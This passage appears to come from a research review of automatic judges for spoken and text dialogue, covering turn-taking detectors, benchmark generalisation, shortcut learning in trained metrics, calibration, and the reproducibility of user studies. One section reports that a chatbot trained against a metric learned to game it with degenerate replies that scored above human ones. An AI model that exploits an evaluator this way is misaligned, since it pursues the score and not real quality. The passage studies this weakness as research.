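- **Continuation:** the same speaker carries on.
- **Backchannel:** the listener backchannels during the other person's turn.
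- **Turn change:** the other speaker takes over.
- **Interruption:** both people are talking, and neither is just backchannelling.
- **Silence:** nobody is talking.

The program recognised backchannels with a list of common one-word and two-word phrases, such as "okay" and "I see". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may miss some backchannels.

The judge bases each prediction on the last 30 seconds of audio, with both voices mixed into one channel. Whisper, a speech recognition model, converts the audio into vectors, and one additional layer turns the vector for the latest moment into five probabilities, one for each label. These probabilities describe the next 40 milliseconds, so the judge makes 25 predictions per second. It has no access to later audio, so what the system did next cannot influence the prediction.

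Thresholds turn the probabilities into verdicts. When the user pauses, the judge's verdict is that the system should speak if

P(turn change) − P(continuation) > 0

Suppose the probabilities are 0.35 for a turn change and 0.25 for a continuation. The difference is positive, so a system that stays silent here disagrees with the judge. For interruptions the rule is

P(interruption) − P(continuation) > −0.45

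If an interruption has a probability of 0.20 and a continuation 0.60, the difference is −0.40, and the moment still counts as suitable for an interruption. The threshold has to be low because interruptions are rare. Continuation and silence together make up more than 95% of the labels. For a backchannel, a probability above 0.1 is enough. Arora and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best agreement with what people did in the validation conversations.

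For each kind of decision, a system's score is the share of its decisions that match the judge's verdicts. If a system stays silent at 100 pauses and the judge labels 53 of them as continuations, its score for staying silent is 53%.

At the time, a prompted judge was not a realistic alternative to a trained one. On test sets where chance accuracy was 50%, GPT-4o, using Whisper transcripts, predicted turn changes with 62% accuracy but did no better than chance on backchannels and interruptions. The trained judge scored 75 to 79% on all three. These results are now old, and GPT-4o had no access to the audio.

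### The case that it generalises

Arora and colleagues tested the judge on two collections it was not trained on. The Columbia Games Corpus contains about ten hours of task-oriented conversation, and Fisher is a large collection of general conversation. The table gives ROC-AUC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50.

| Label | Switchboard | Columbia Games | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 93.3 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
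| Backchannel | 89.4 | 94.0 | 83.3 |
| Turn change | 90.8 | 81.6 | 91.6 |
| Interruption | 91.3 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| Silence | 95.1 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| Overall | 92.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |

The overall score falls by no more than a point, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the judge generalises strongly and can substitute for human judgments. But the overall score is an unweighted average of the five labels, so gains on one label offset losses on another. On Columbia Games, the score for turn changes drops from 90.8 to 81.6, while the score for backchannels rises by nearly five points. The judge becomes twice as likely to score a random non-event above a real turn change (18.4%, up from 9.2%). Turn changes matter most for assessing whether a voice assistant speaks at the right time.

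On Fisher, the judge's weak label is backchannels, where its score falls from 89.4 to 83.3. Some of that drop may come from the reference labels, because Fisher's transcribers worked quickly and left large portions out. Arora and colleagues excluded the worst stretches and corrected the timestamps with software. Fisher is also a mild test of generalisation. Lu and colleagues list both Fisher and Switchboard as collections of two-speaker English telephone calls, so Fisher mainly tests the judge on new callers and later recordings.

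Even in-domain, a high ROC-AUC did not guarantee accurate verdicts. Arora and colleagues report an F1 score of only 54.8 for turn changes in the validation conversations, although ROC-AUC was 90.3. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct.

### Agreement with what people did

A more direct check is to apply the thresholds to human conversations and count how often the judge's verdict matches the speakers' decisions. Arora and colleagues did this on Switchboard and, without resetting the thresholds, on Columbia Games. Random guessing would match 50% of the decisions in every row.

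| What the person did | Switchboard | Columbia Games |
|---|---|---|
| Listener spoke up after a pause | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Speaker continued after a pause | 74.9% | 61.9% |
| Listener backchannelled | 71.7% | 66.2% |
| Listener did not backchannel | 74.9% | 82.1% |
| Listener interrupted | 78.1% | 65.5% |
| Listener did not interrupt | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Interrupter took the floor | 63.1% | 70.8% |
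| Interrupter did not take the floor | 55.3% | 54.5% |

Only one figure for Switchboard and two for Columbia Games exceed 80%. Arora and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, and warn that conclusions about how a system handles being interrupted are less reliable than the rest. They add that anyone could substitute a more accurate predictor and keep the rest of the method.

Perfect agreement is not a reasonable target, because a listener who stayed silent could often have said "uh-huh" just as naturally. But this limits the figures in both columns, so it does not explain why two of them are 13 points lower on Columbia Games. There, the judge called for a change of speaker at 38% of the pauses after which the speaker carried on, compared with 25% on Switchboard.

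This loss affects what the judge can establish about a machine. When people talked with Moshi, an open full-duplex system, the judge agreed with 52.8% of Moshi's decisions to let the user continue. That is 22 points below the figure for people on Switchboard, but only 9 points below the figure for people on Columbia Games, so much of Moshi's apparent deficit could come from the change in the kind of conversation. The result for interruptions is more reliable, because the judge agreed with 35.7% of Moshi's, about 30 points below the lower of the two human figures.

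The thresholds add more uncertainty than Arora and colleagues suggest. They varied most of them from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, reported margins of error of at most 7.5 points for the agreement figures, and concluded that the method needs little tuning. Their formula divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of thresholds tried, which was 100, so trying more thresholds would shrink the margin even if agreement varied just as much. The standard deviation itself reaches about 38 points. The range includes thresholds that nobody would choose, but a judge this sensitive to them may well need new ones for a new kind of conversation.

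### A harder test on six kinds of conversation

In August 2026, the voice technology company Sesame and several partners released a benchmark that includes the same judge. In their announcement, *TurnBench*, Eskimez, Kumar and colleagues argue that Switchboard's phone calls between strangers have a particular rhythm, and that a model can do well on them but poorly on other conversations. They also object to identifying backchannels from a fixed list of phrases, the method used for the judge's training labels.

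*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 hours of English conversation between 53 pairs of voice actors, recorded in a studio with each speaker on a separate channel. Its 154 conversations cover six types (casual, task-oriented, instructional, collaborative, argumentative and narrative). Three annotators labelled each conversation, with good agreement (kappa = 0.78). The benchmark included an event only if at least two of them gave it the same label and nearly the same timing. About 86% of the annotators' labels met this standard. Most of the rest concerned overlapping speech that one annotator called an interruption and another called a backchannel or an ordinary turn, so the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest cases.

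A detector must list the times when a speaker finished a turn or a listener interrupted. A time counts as correct if it falls between a quarter of a second before the event and three seconds after it. Reporting the end of a turn during a mid-turn pause is a false positive, and so is reporting an interruption when the listener only backchannelled or made a noise. A detector that simply reacts to loudness found 99.6% of the interruptions but also flagged 44.5% of the backchannels and noises, so it would look excellent if false positives weren't counted.

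Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems. The Switchboard-trained judge detected 82.6% of turn ends but only 57.3% of interruptions, with a false positive rate of about 8% for each. Voice activity projection (VAP), which predicts whether each speaker will be talking over the next couple of seconds, detected 84.5% of turn ends and 94.5% of interruptions. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate.

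| Conversation type | Judge, turn ends | Judge, interruptions | VAP, turn ends | VAP, interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | 83% / 9% | 60% / 8% | 88% / 4% | 95% / 9% |
| Casual | 81% / 7% | 56% / 11% | 82% / 7% | 94% / 13% |
| Collaborative | 82% / 9% | 50% / 6% | 84% / 6% | 94% / 12% |
| Instructional | 85% / 6% | 58% / 7% | 85% / 3% | 93% / 9% |
| Narrative | 81% / 8% | 69% / 8% | 82% / 7% | 93% / 9% |
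| Task-oriented | 85% / 6% | 53% / 7% | 86% / 5% | 98% / 12% |

The judge's recall for turn ends hardly varies between types of conversation, but its recall for interruptions ranges from 50% in collaborative conversations to 69% in narrative ones. The narrative figure is the least certain, because the corpus has only 85 agreed interruptions in narrative conversations. False positives on interruptions were higher in casual than in argumentative conversation for every system that attempted the task.

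The judge did well on the part of conversation that resembles its training data and poorly on the part that differs. Switchboard and TurnBench have nearly the same median gap between speakers (0.36 and 0.38 seconds) and the same median pause within a turn (0.51 seconds). But TurnBench has more than twice as many interruptions per minute (2.04 against 0.86), and 64% of its changes of speaker begin in overlap, against 43% in Switchboard. The comparison is rough because Jiang and colleagues derived the Switchboard figures from word timings, without human labels.

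False positives would inflate both detectors' counts, because the corpus contains only 1,151 agreed interruptions but 17,511 backchannels and noises. At the rates above, the judge would flag about 660 real interruptions and 1,400 false ones, for a total 1.8 times the true number. VAP would flag about 1,090 real ones and 1,870 false ones, for a total 2.6 times the true number. VAP would therefore give a less accurate estimate of how often a system interrupts, despite its much better recall.

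### How much of the gap comes from the training data

Jiang and colleagues did not score the judge on Switchboard under TurnBench's rules, so we don't know how far training on telephone calls explains the 57.3%. The judge might miss many interruptions in telephone calls too.

They also chose a new threshold for each adjustable detector, using a separate set of 38 conversations from the same corpus and picking the one with the highest recall that kept false positives within 10%. This removes any error from thresholds that suited Switchboard but not the new conversations. The judge in *Talking Turns* is not adjusted this way, so it could do worse in practice than it did on TurnBench.

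Some of the judge's rivals also had the advantage of being trained on TurnBench's own 104 hours of labelled conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on these wherever they had access to a training procedure, including three built on the speech model WavLM, two of which were also trained on Switchboard. They ran published models and commercial tools unchanged. They call the judge the "Switchboard model", which suggests that they used the version distributed by the speech toolkit ESPnet without retraining it, but they don't say whether they trained VAP on TurnBench or ran it unchanged. One public version of VAP was trained on Switchboard and Fisher. If they ran that version, telephone training cannot explain why the judge did so much worse than VAP.

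Other results suggest that training on the benchmark's own data was neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection. Kyutai's turn-end detector found 89.8% of interruptions, with a false positive rate of 8.1%, although it ran unchanged and has no specific output for them. Two of the WavLM detectors, trained on the benchmark's conversations, found only about 40% of the turn ends.

The detectors' speed probably explains more of the difference. The judge typically reported an interruption 210 milliseconds after it began, and VAP after 994 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues note that an interruption and a backchannel are indistinguishable at the start, so a detector that decides early must either miss interruptions or flag backchannels as interruptions. VAP's later decisions are based on more speech. Arora and colleagues built their judge to predict what would happen in the next 40 milliseconds,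 whereas TurnBench gives credit for detecting an interruption up to three seconds after it starts.

The input and the labels differ as well. The judge receives both voices mixed, while VAP gets them on separate channels. Running the judge on each channel separately raised its recall for interruptions only to 61.1% and increased false positives to 13.5%, but the judge had been trained on mixed audio. Its training labels also count failed attempts to interrupt as interruptions, whereas TurnBench scores only attempts in which the listener takes the floor.

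The results support a limited version of the complaint by Lin and colleagues. The judge recognises turn ends in several kinds of English conversation about as well as VAP does, so it is not confined to telephone calls. It performs poorly on interruptions, but this could be due to its design as easily as its training corpus.

The judge is also no longer among the best detectors. By late November 2026, it had fallen to 16th place on the leaderboard on Sesame's *TurnBench* site, where an outside entry found 98.3% of turn ends with a false positive rate of 6.5%. Anyone using the method in *Talking Turns* today could start from a much stronger predictor.

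Switching to another language is a bigger change than switching to another kind of English conversation. Eskimez and colleagues cite average gaps between turns of about 7 milliseconds in Japanese and 470 in Danish, so a reply that seems prompt in one language could seem late in another. In *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, Inoue, Jiang and colleagues found that a VAP model trained on only English, Mandarin or Japanese made poor predictions in the other two languages. A single model trained on all three did about as well as the single-language models did in their own languages, which suggests that broader training data can solve this problem.

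### Testing the judge on conversations with machines

All the human decisions and labels used to check the judge come from conversations between people, but the judge is meant to assess conversations between a person and a machine, which can contain much more silence. Gaps between speakers took up 3.7% of the time on Switchboard, 11.8% when people talked with Moshi, and 32.5% with a slower system that chained together speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. The judge's 30 seconds of context can therefore contain far more silence than it usually did in training. When the judge's prediction differs from what such a system did, the system may have mistimed its reply, or the judge may have predicted poorly because the input was unfamiliar. Arora and colleagues listened to some of the recordings and confirmed that Moshi sometimes failed to speak when the user had finished, but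 they did not measure how often the judge was right.

Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) come closer to the necessary test in *TurnNat*. Their model learns from natural conversations and scores a dialogue by how improbable its timing is. They tested it on pairs of clips, one natural and one with altered timing, and used human ratings to confirm that the altered clips sounded less natural. The model picked out the unnatural timing, but artificial alterations may not resemble the mistakes that dialogue systems make.

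A direct test would use recordings of people talking with several current systems. Annotators would hear each recording up to the moment the system made a decision, without learning what it did, and mark whether speaking, waiting and backchannelling would each be acceptable. Several annotators would need to label each moment, because more than one action can be right. The test would also need extra examples of overlapping speech, since interruptions made up only about 0.5% of Moshi's decisions while the user was speaking.

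Researchers could then compare the judge's verdicts with the annotators' labels, first using the Switchboard thresholds and then new ones, to measure how much of the error changing the thresholds can remove. The same annotators should also label moments from Switchboard and TurnBench, to separate the effect of moving beyond telephone calls from the effect of talking to a machine. Retraining the same judge on TurnBench's 104 hours, or on labelled conversations with machines, would isolate the effect of the training corpus.

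## Why does a judge fail on conversations unlike its training data?

A judge's agreement with people can drop on new conversations for at least four reasons. The judge may have learned a shortcut that works only on its training data. The new conversations may contain material it never learned to assess. The new annotators may define the right answer differently. The mix of good and bad cases may also have changed, which can lower the reported figures even if the judge is as accurate as before. Several of these causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

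### Topic overlap as a shortcut

Most trained metrics learn to reject random replies, which are usually off topic, so a model can do well in training just by checking whether a reply is on topic. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, describe seven kinds of mistake that this check misses. In one of their examples, an interviewer asks what starting salary the candidate expects, and the reply is "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." The reply is on topic, but it would make sense only if the interviewer said it.

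*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces DailyDialog++, a dataset built to test for this shortcut. Annotators wrote five suitable replies to each of about 19,000 short conversations. For about 11,000 of the conversations, they also wrote five unsuitable replies that use words from the conversation or closely related ones. Two other annotators checked each unsuitable reply.

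The best judge in the study was DEB, a version of BERT. The researchers trained it on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, and then on DailyDialog++ with random replies as the wrong answers. DEB classified 88% of replies correctly when the unsuitable ones were random, but only 67% when annotators had written them to share words with the conversation. The suitable replies were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from the unsuitable ones. DEB wrongly accepted 11% of the random replies and 54% of the annotators' replies.

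Training on more data of the same kind hardly helped with word-sharing replies. Before DEB was trained on any of DailyDialog++, the Reddit training raised its accuracy from 73% to 84% on the test with random replies, but only from 58% to 60% on the test with word-sharing replies. The Reddit data also used random replies as wrong answers, so it mostly trained the model to reject random replies, which is the easier task.

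### Looking for bad replies that score well

Researchers can also find shortcuts by giving a judge replies that no person would accept. In 2019, Sai and colleagues tested ADEM on altered versions of Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher out of 5. ADEM gave the original replies an average of 2.75, and it gave the same average when their words were in reverse order. The average rose to 3.03 when each reply was replaced with a copy of the conversation. The sentence "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the real reply in 87% of conversations. The researchers also searched a large collection of tweets for the replies that ADEM scored highest, and people gave 250 of these an average rating of 1.9.

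Some of this weakness comes from ADEM's formula and would remain even with more human ratings. For a given conversation and reference reply, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the candidate reply's vector, minus a constant. A candidate whose vector lies halfway between those of two good replies therefore gets the average of their scores, even if the candidate is nonsense.

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) searched automatically for replies that a trained metric scores highly. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot further by reinforcement learning, with the metric's score as the reward. The chatbot wrote a reply, the metric scored it, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot ended up copying parts of the conversation, giving the same reply to everything, or filling a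 fixed template with words from the conversation. Its replies should have improved if the metric measured quality.

Across six metrics and three datasets, the generated replies scored higher on average than human ones in 15 of the 18 combinations. On PersonaChat, a metric called ATT scored a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words at 0.81, compared with 0.002 for human replies.

Unfamiliar topics cannot explain all of these failures. Deriu and colleagues trained one of the metrics, USR, separately on each dataset, so it was scoring strange replies to familiar kinds of conversation. A metric can therefore correlate well with human ratings in-domain and still rely on a shortcut. Few developers would deliberately train a chatbot this way, but a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring version is doing the same search more slowly.

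Some of these tricks work less well on newer judges. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) compares the real reply in each of 160 conversations with up to 20 bad or altered replies and counts how often the real one does not score higher. The table gives the results for replies that repeat the previous message or a supplied fact. UniEval is a trained metric, and the others are prompted judges whose scores are averages weighted by the model's probabilities.

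| Judge | DailyDialog | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 76% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 9% |
| Mixtral | 35% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5% | 4% |

UniEval does much better on Topical-Chat, the dataset its developers used to build its training data. That training can explain only part of the improvement, because GPT-3.5 and Mixtral also improve sharply there without any such training as judges. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that repetition is easier to spot in Topical-Chat because its replies are about three times as long.

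The researchers also compared two ways of getting a score from GPT-4o. On DailyDialog, scores requested directly agreed slightly better with human ratings than weighted averages did, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. But when the researchers added a label such as "user:" to the start of the real reply, the unlabelled version did not score higher than the labelled one 27% of the time under direct scoring, compared with 3% under the weighted average. Many of those failures were ties, which are common when a judge gives whole numbers. Still, the correlations did not reveal such a large difference between the two methods.

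If a judge's score hardly changes after someone scrambles the reply or replaces it with a copy of the user's last message, the judge is probably relying on a shortcut.

### Harder wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to train the judge on wrong answers that it cannot detect with the shortcut. The table shows the accuracy of DEB and of RUBER-Large, a bigger version of RUBER, after training on different wrong answers from DailyDialog++.

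| Wrong answers in training | DEB, random test | DEB, word-sharing test | RUBER-Large, random test | RUBER-Large, word-sharing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88% | 67% | 82% | 69% |
| Word-sharing | 86% | 82% | 64% | 90% |
| Both | 89% | 93% | 80% | 87% |

RUBER-Large began accepting many random replies when it was trained only on word-sharing ones. DEB did best when trained on a mixture of the two. After word-sharing replies for just 100 conversations were added to its random training replies, DEB recognised 71% of the word-sharing replies in the test, up from 46%.

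The 93% probably overstates the improvement. After training on both kinds, DEB did better on the word-sharing replies, which are meant to be harder, than on the random ones. The annotators' unsuitable replies may have a recognisable style. They average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the suitable ones, so length alone is a clue. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021) warns that trained judges can overfit to the method that produced their bad examples.

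Gupta and colleagues ran a better test of whether the benefit carries over by training on machine-made wrong answers and testing on human-written ones. Their program blanks out words in a real reply and has a language model fill the gaps as if the reply belonged to a different conversation. In one altered reply, a speaker who was asked about a hotel stay says they enjoyed it "at the marriage". The trained model then had to pick the real reply from six candidates. Compared with training on random replies, training on the machine-made ones raised its success rate from 68% to 76% when the wrong answers were human-written, but lowered it from 85% to 82% when they were random.

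In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) had a large language model write the wrong answers and found that these worked better than those from earlier automatic methods. However, they tested models that choose a reply, not models that score one.

A prompted judge may have the opposite problem and reject suitable replies. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, found that GPT-4 rejected 97% of the unsuitable replies in DailyDialog++ that shared words with the conversation, but accepted only 80% of the suitable ones. It was too strict about replies that continued the conversation in an unexpected way, though it did not rely on topic overlap. A small model, which had the advantage of being trained on DailyDialog++, accepted 92% of the suitable replies and rejected 90% of the word-sharing ones.

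### Unfamiliar material

A judge that doesn't rely on an obvious shortcut can still lack the knowledge to assess a new topic, language or style. To isolate this cause, researchers have to change the conversations but keep the task the same. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues nearly did this by testing DEB on three datasets it had not trained on, again using random replies as the wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 88% on DailyDialog++ to 83% on Twitter, 79% on PersonaChat and 63% on Holl-E.

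But the same shortcut may explain the low result on Holl-E. All Holl-E conversations are about films, so a random reply from another conversation is also about a film, and checking the topic no longer distinguishes it from the real reply.

Training a judge on several kinds of conversation can help if the examples are good. In *MDD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) first trained a "teacher" model on DailyDialog++ to label replies as suitable, unsuitable despite sharing words with the conversation, or random. They then collected conversations from four datasets and used programs to create extra replies, for example by deleting words or swapping in replies from elsewhere. The teacher labelled all of these, and the researchers discarded any labels with less than 70% confidence. They trained a "student" model on 600,000 of the remaining examples.

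The student's Spearman correlation with human judgments, averaged over six benchmarks, was 0.48, up from 0.37 for the teacher. The largest gain, from 0.22 to 0.52, was on Topical-Chat, one of the four datasets in the new training material. Twitter and film dialogue were not in that material. The correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.23 on Twitter but rose from 0.38 to 0.54 on film dialogue.

Training on more varied conversations was not enough by itself. The researchers retrained three older metrics on the four datasets combined, using each metric's usual method. One improved slightly on average, from 0.35 to 0.37, and the other two got worse. USR fell from 0.57 to 0.17 on PersonaChat, even though PersonaChat was part of its training data. The teacher's labels and the filtering therefore seem to have mattered as much as the range of conversations.

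If unfamiliar material is the cause, the judge's errors should be concentrated in recognisable groups of conversations, such as those in one language or the longest ones, while people still agree about those cases. For example, the MDD-Eval student model gave a high score to a suggestion about a bookshop in a conversation about a bus pass. The suggestion fitted the previous message, but the model did not account for the subject of the longer conversation.

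### A different right answer

Sometimes the judge has learned a different standard from the one the annotators use. Part of the disagreement between the *Talking Turns* judge and TurnBench, for example, is about whether a failed attempt to interrupt counts as an interruption.

Generic replies cause a similar problem in text. Lowe and colleagues note that people often rate them as highly appropriate because they fit so many conversations. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, a set of metrics for whole conversations, treat replies such as "Ok" and "Good to know" as signs that a speaker is not interested in the topic. A judge trained on appropriateness ratings could score "Good to know" highly, which would be wrong when the new annotators are rating depth.

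The same researchers measured how far such standards differ in FED, a dataset in which five people rated each conversation for 11 qualities, including coherence, likability and depth. The correlations between pairs of qualities ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. So a judge that perfectly reproduced the ratings of one quality could have a correlation of only 0.38 with the ratings of another, even though the conversations and raters were the same.

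Annotators can also understand the same word differently. Agreement among the FED raters was above 0.75 for every quality except consistency, where it was 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low agreement may mean people understand a quality differently.

When a judge fails on new conversations, it is often hard to tell whether the material is unfamiliar or the standard for rating it has changed. DialogRPT, for example, learned from Reddit which comments attract votes and replies. Vasselli and colleagues found that its overall score had a correlation of 0.02 with people's ratings on DailyDialog. They suggest that Reddit may not resemble everyday conversation and that popularity is a poor measure of quality, and their results fit both explanations.

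To test whether a judge fails because the labelling standard has changed, annotators could label the same new conversations twice, once under the judge's original guidelines and once under the new ones. If the judge agrees with the first set of labels but not the second, the standard has changed. The judge should then be retrained on labels made under the new guidelines, since more labels made under the old ones would reinforce the old standard. There is little direct evidence on how many labels this takes. Singh and colleagues found that fresh training examples helped their judges, but the correct answers to their maths and exam questions never changed, so they did not test a change of standard.

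### Rarer events and old thresholds

When interruptions are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's flags are right, even if it recognises interruptions equally well. Suppose a detector finds 90% of interruptions and wrongly flags 10% of other turns. If half of 1,000 turns contain an interruption, it flags 450 real ones and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 5% of the turns contain one, it flags 45 real ones and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its flags are right.

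In general,

share of flags that are right = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

where R is the recall, F is the false positive rate and p is the share of turns that contain the event.

As chatbots improve, bad replies become rarer, so a larger share of a judge's rejections are wrong if its error rates stay the same. After training on random replies, DEB rejected 46% of the unsuitable replies in DailyDialog++ that shared words with the conversation, and 12% of the suitable ones. Half of the replies in that test were unsuitable, so 79% of DEB's rejections were correct. If only 5% of a chatbot's replies were unsuitable in this way, the same error rates would make 17% of DEB's rejections correct.

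If only the base rate has changed, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and so does ROC-AUC, because it depends only on those two rates. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, changes, and so does F1.

We can correct for this by recalibrating the judge, adjusting its probabilities or its threshold to the new base rate. If the judge's probabilities were accurate before, we can multiply the odds it gives by the new odds of the event divided by the old odds. When an event goes from 50% of cases to 5%, its odds go from 1:1 to 1:19. A score of 0.9, which is odds of 9:1, becomes 9:19, or a probability of 32%. To flag only the turns that are more likely than not to contain the event, we have to raise the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.95.

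Sai, Mohankumar et al. and Zhao et al. both found that a threshold of 0.5 worked well on DailyDialog++. But their tests contained equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable replies, which is unlikely in conversations with a good chatbot. Choosing a better threshold requires some labelled examples from the new conversations, to estimate how common unsuitable replies are.

Recalibration cannot help when a judge gives real events and non-events similar scores. For example, the Switchboard-trained judge missed many of TurnBench's interruptions even with a new threshold.

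### Lower correlations from an equally good judge

Correlations also depend on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a reply plus a random error of a fixed size. If the replies range from nonsense to excellent, the differences in quality are large compared with the errors, and the correlation is high. If all the replies come from good systems, the errors are the same size but the differences in quality are smaller, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the new correlation is

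r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the old correlation and u is the new spread of quality (its standard deviation) divided by the old. If r is 0.6 and the spread halves, r′ is 0.35.

In the MDD-Eval results, the average correlation of six existing metrics was between 0.41 and 0.51 on each of the three benchmarks that include randomly drawn replies, and between 0.20 and 0.28 on each of the other three. Random replies widen the range of quality, which may explain the difference. But most of these metrics had also learned to reject random replies, so topic overlap could explain it too.

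ADEM's correlation averaged 0.13 on replies from unseen sources, while the same retrained versions averaged 0.37 on the full test set. According to the formula, range restriction could explain the whole drop only if the spread of quality within one source were about a third of the spread across all four. That would be surprisingly narrow, so ADEM probably did judge unfamiliar sources less accurately.

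Noise in the human ratings lowers correlations further, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences instead of noise. A judge that always gives the same score to the same reply has a reliability of 1, so only noise in the human ratings lowers its measured correlation with them. If we treat the agreement figures from FED as reliabilities, a judge with a true correlation of 0.7 would have a measured correlation of 0.61 on a quality with a reliability of 0.75, but only 0.52 on consistency. FED has five raters per conversation, and averaging their ratings would reduce this gap.

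Range restriction also makes the ratings less reliable, because the raters' errors stay the same size while the real differences in quality shrink. If a judge has a true correlation of 0.6 with quality and the ratings have a reliability of 0.75, the observed correlation is 0.52. If the spread of quality then halves, the true correlation falls to 0.35 and the reliability to 0.43, so the observed correlation falls to 0.23. The judge's errors are no larger than before, so retraining it to fit the new conversations may not help. Averaging five ratings of each reply would raise the observed correlation to 0.31.

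## What does a user study cost, and why is it hard to repeat?

Lin and colleagues also complained that human evaluations are expensive and hard to reproduce, and developers still say so. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons difficult to repeat, though they, like Lin and colleagues, are presenting an alternative.

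*Talking Turns* illustrates both problems. Arora and colleagues had to run a user study to collect conversations with machines for their judge to assess. They recorded 4 hours and 5 minutes of conversation with Moshi, and 3 hours and 35 minutes with the slower system that chains separate models together, in sessions of nearly five minutes each. Eleven people took part, mostly the authors and their research colleagues.

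### Recruitment

Another team would struggle to find similar participants. Speech researchers know where these systems tend to fail, so as participants they may speak more carefully than a customer would, or deliberately test weak points. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but point out that a laboratory setting lets researchers ask participants to interrupt the system and to discuss the experience. Convenience samples are still common. *Feedback by Design* (2026), for example, recruited 22 volunteers through mailing lists and internal channels at technology companies and universities.

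Platforms such as Prolific, which pay people to take part in research, make recruitment easier to repeat because a second team can apply the same entry rules. These rules vary between studies. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) accepted US adults who used AI assistants at least monthly and had an approval rate of at least 95% over 100 or more earlier submissions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) required English as a first language, 200 earlier studies and an approval rate above 99%.

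Recruiting by the same rules will not produce the same participants. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that ratings of the same chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different people were working on different days.

Published papers often report too little about their participants for anyone to recruit a comparable group. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers usually reported how annotators were recruited, but often omitted the annotators' training, language proficiency, pay and background. Studies that evaluated models were especially likely to omit such details.

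### Instructions and conditions

Arora and colleagues published the instructions they gave participants. People could ask for places to eat in Manhattan, sightseeing tips for New York, feedback on their pronunciation, or help with learning Python or preparing for a hike, or they could choose their own topic. The topic could affect the results, since someone working through a Python problem may pause more than someone chatting about restaurants. The description of the study doesn't give the number of sessions on each topic, the order in which people used the two systems, or the microphones they used.

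Other instructions leave more to the participant. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) told people to converse with each of three voice systems "for several turns". One person might stop after three turns and another after ten. Many papers don't include their instructions. Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), and found that only about half included the guidelines.

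The order of the systems matters because people may rate the second one differently after trying the first. In *A Multi-Level Multimodal Dialogue System for Humanoid Robots* (2026), every participant used two systems to practise for an interview, one for a case study and then the other for an estimation problem. The researchers varied which system came first, so neither system always had the easier topic or the more experienced user.

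Conditions that seem unimportant can also change the ratings. Tan and colleagues had people work with GPT-4o and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first words of each reply. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Some participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. A second team with a slower server could therefore get different ratings for the same model, and wouldn't know why unless both teams had recorded the delays.

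### Live conversations compared with fixed text

A study in which people judge fixed text is much easier to repeat. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) showed 38 people a training conversation about negotiation, with one reply by a language model and one by a person at each of 23 points. Anyone with the materials can show the same replies to new raters, so if the results differ, the cause must be the raters or the procedure. Such studies still have practical problems. The researchers split the conversation into two sessions because a pilot suggested that 23 pairs would tire people, and their report lists 25 men and 14 women, one more than the 38 participants.

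A second team cannot recreate a live conversation, even with the same participants and system, because what the user says depends on the system's replies. Participants also adapt. Someone Moshi has interrupted twice may start leaving shorter pauses, so results can depend on how many sessions each person has already had.

The system may change too. Arora and colleagues used Moshi through its public demonstration page and later added GPT-4o's voice mode, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The operator of a hosted system can update or withdraw it at any time, and then nobody else can repeat the study with the original version. The third system consists of open models, so another team could rebuild it if they knew the exact versions and settings.

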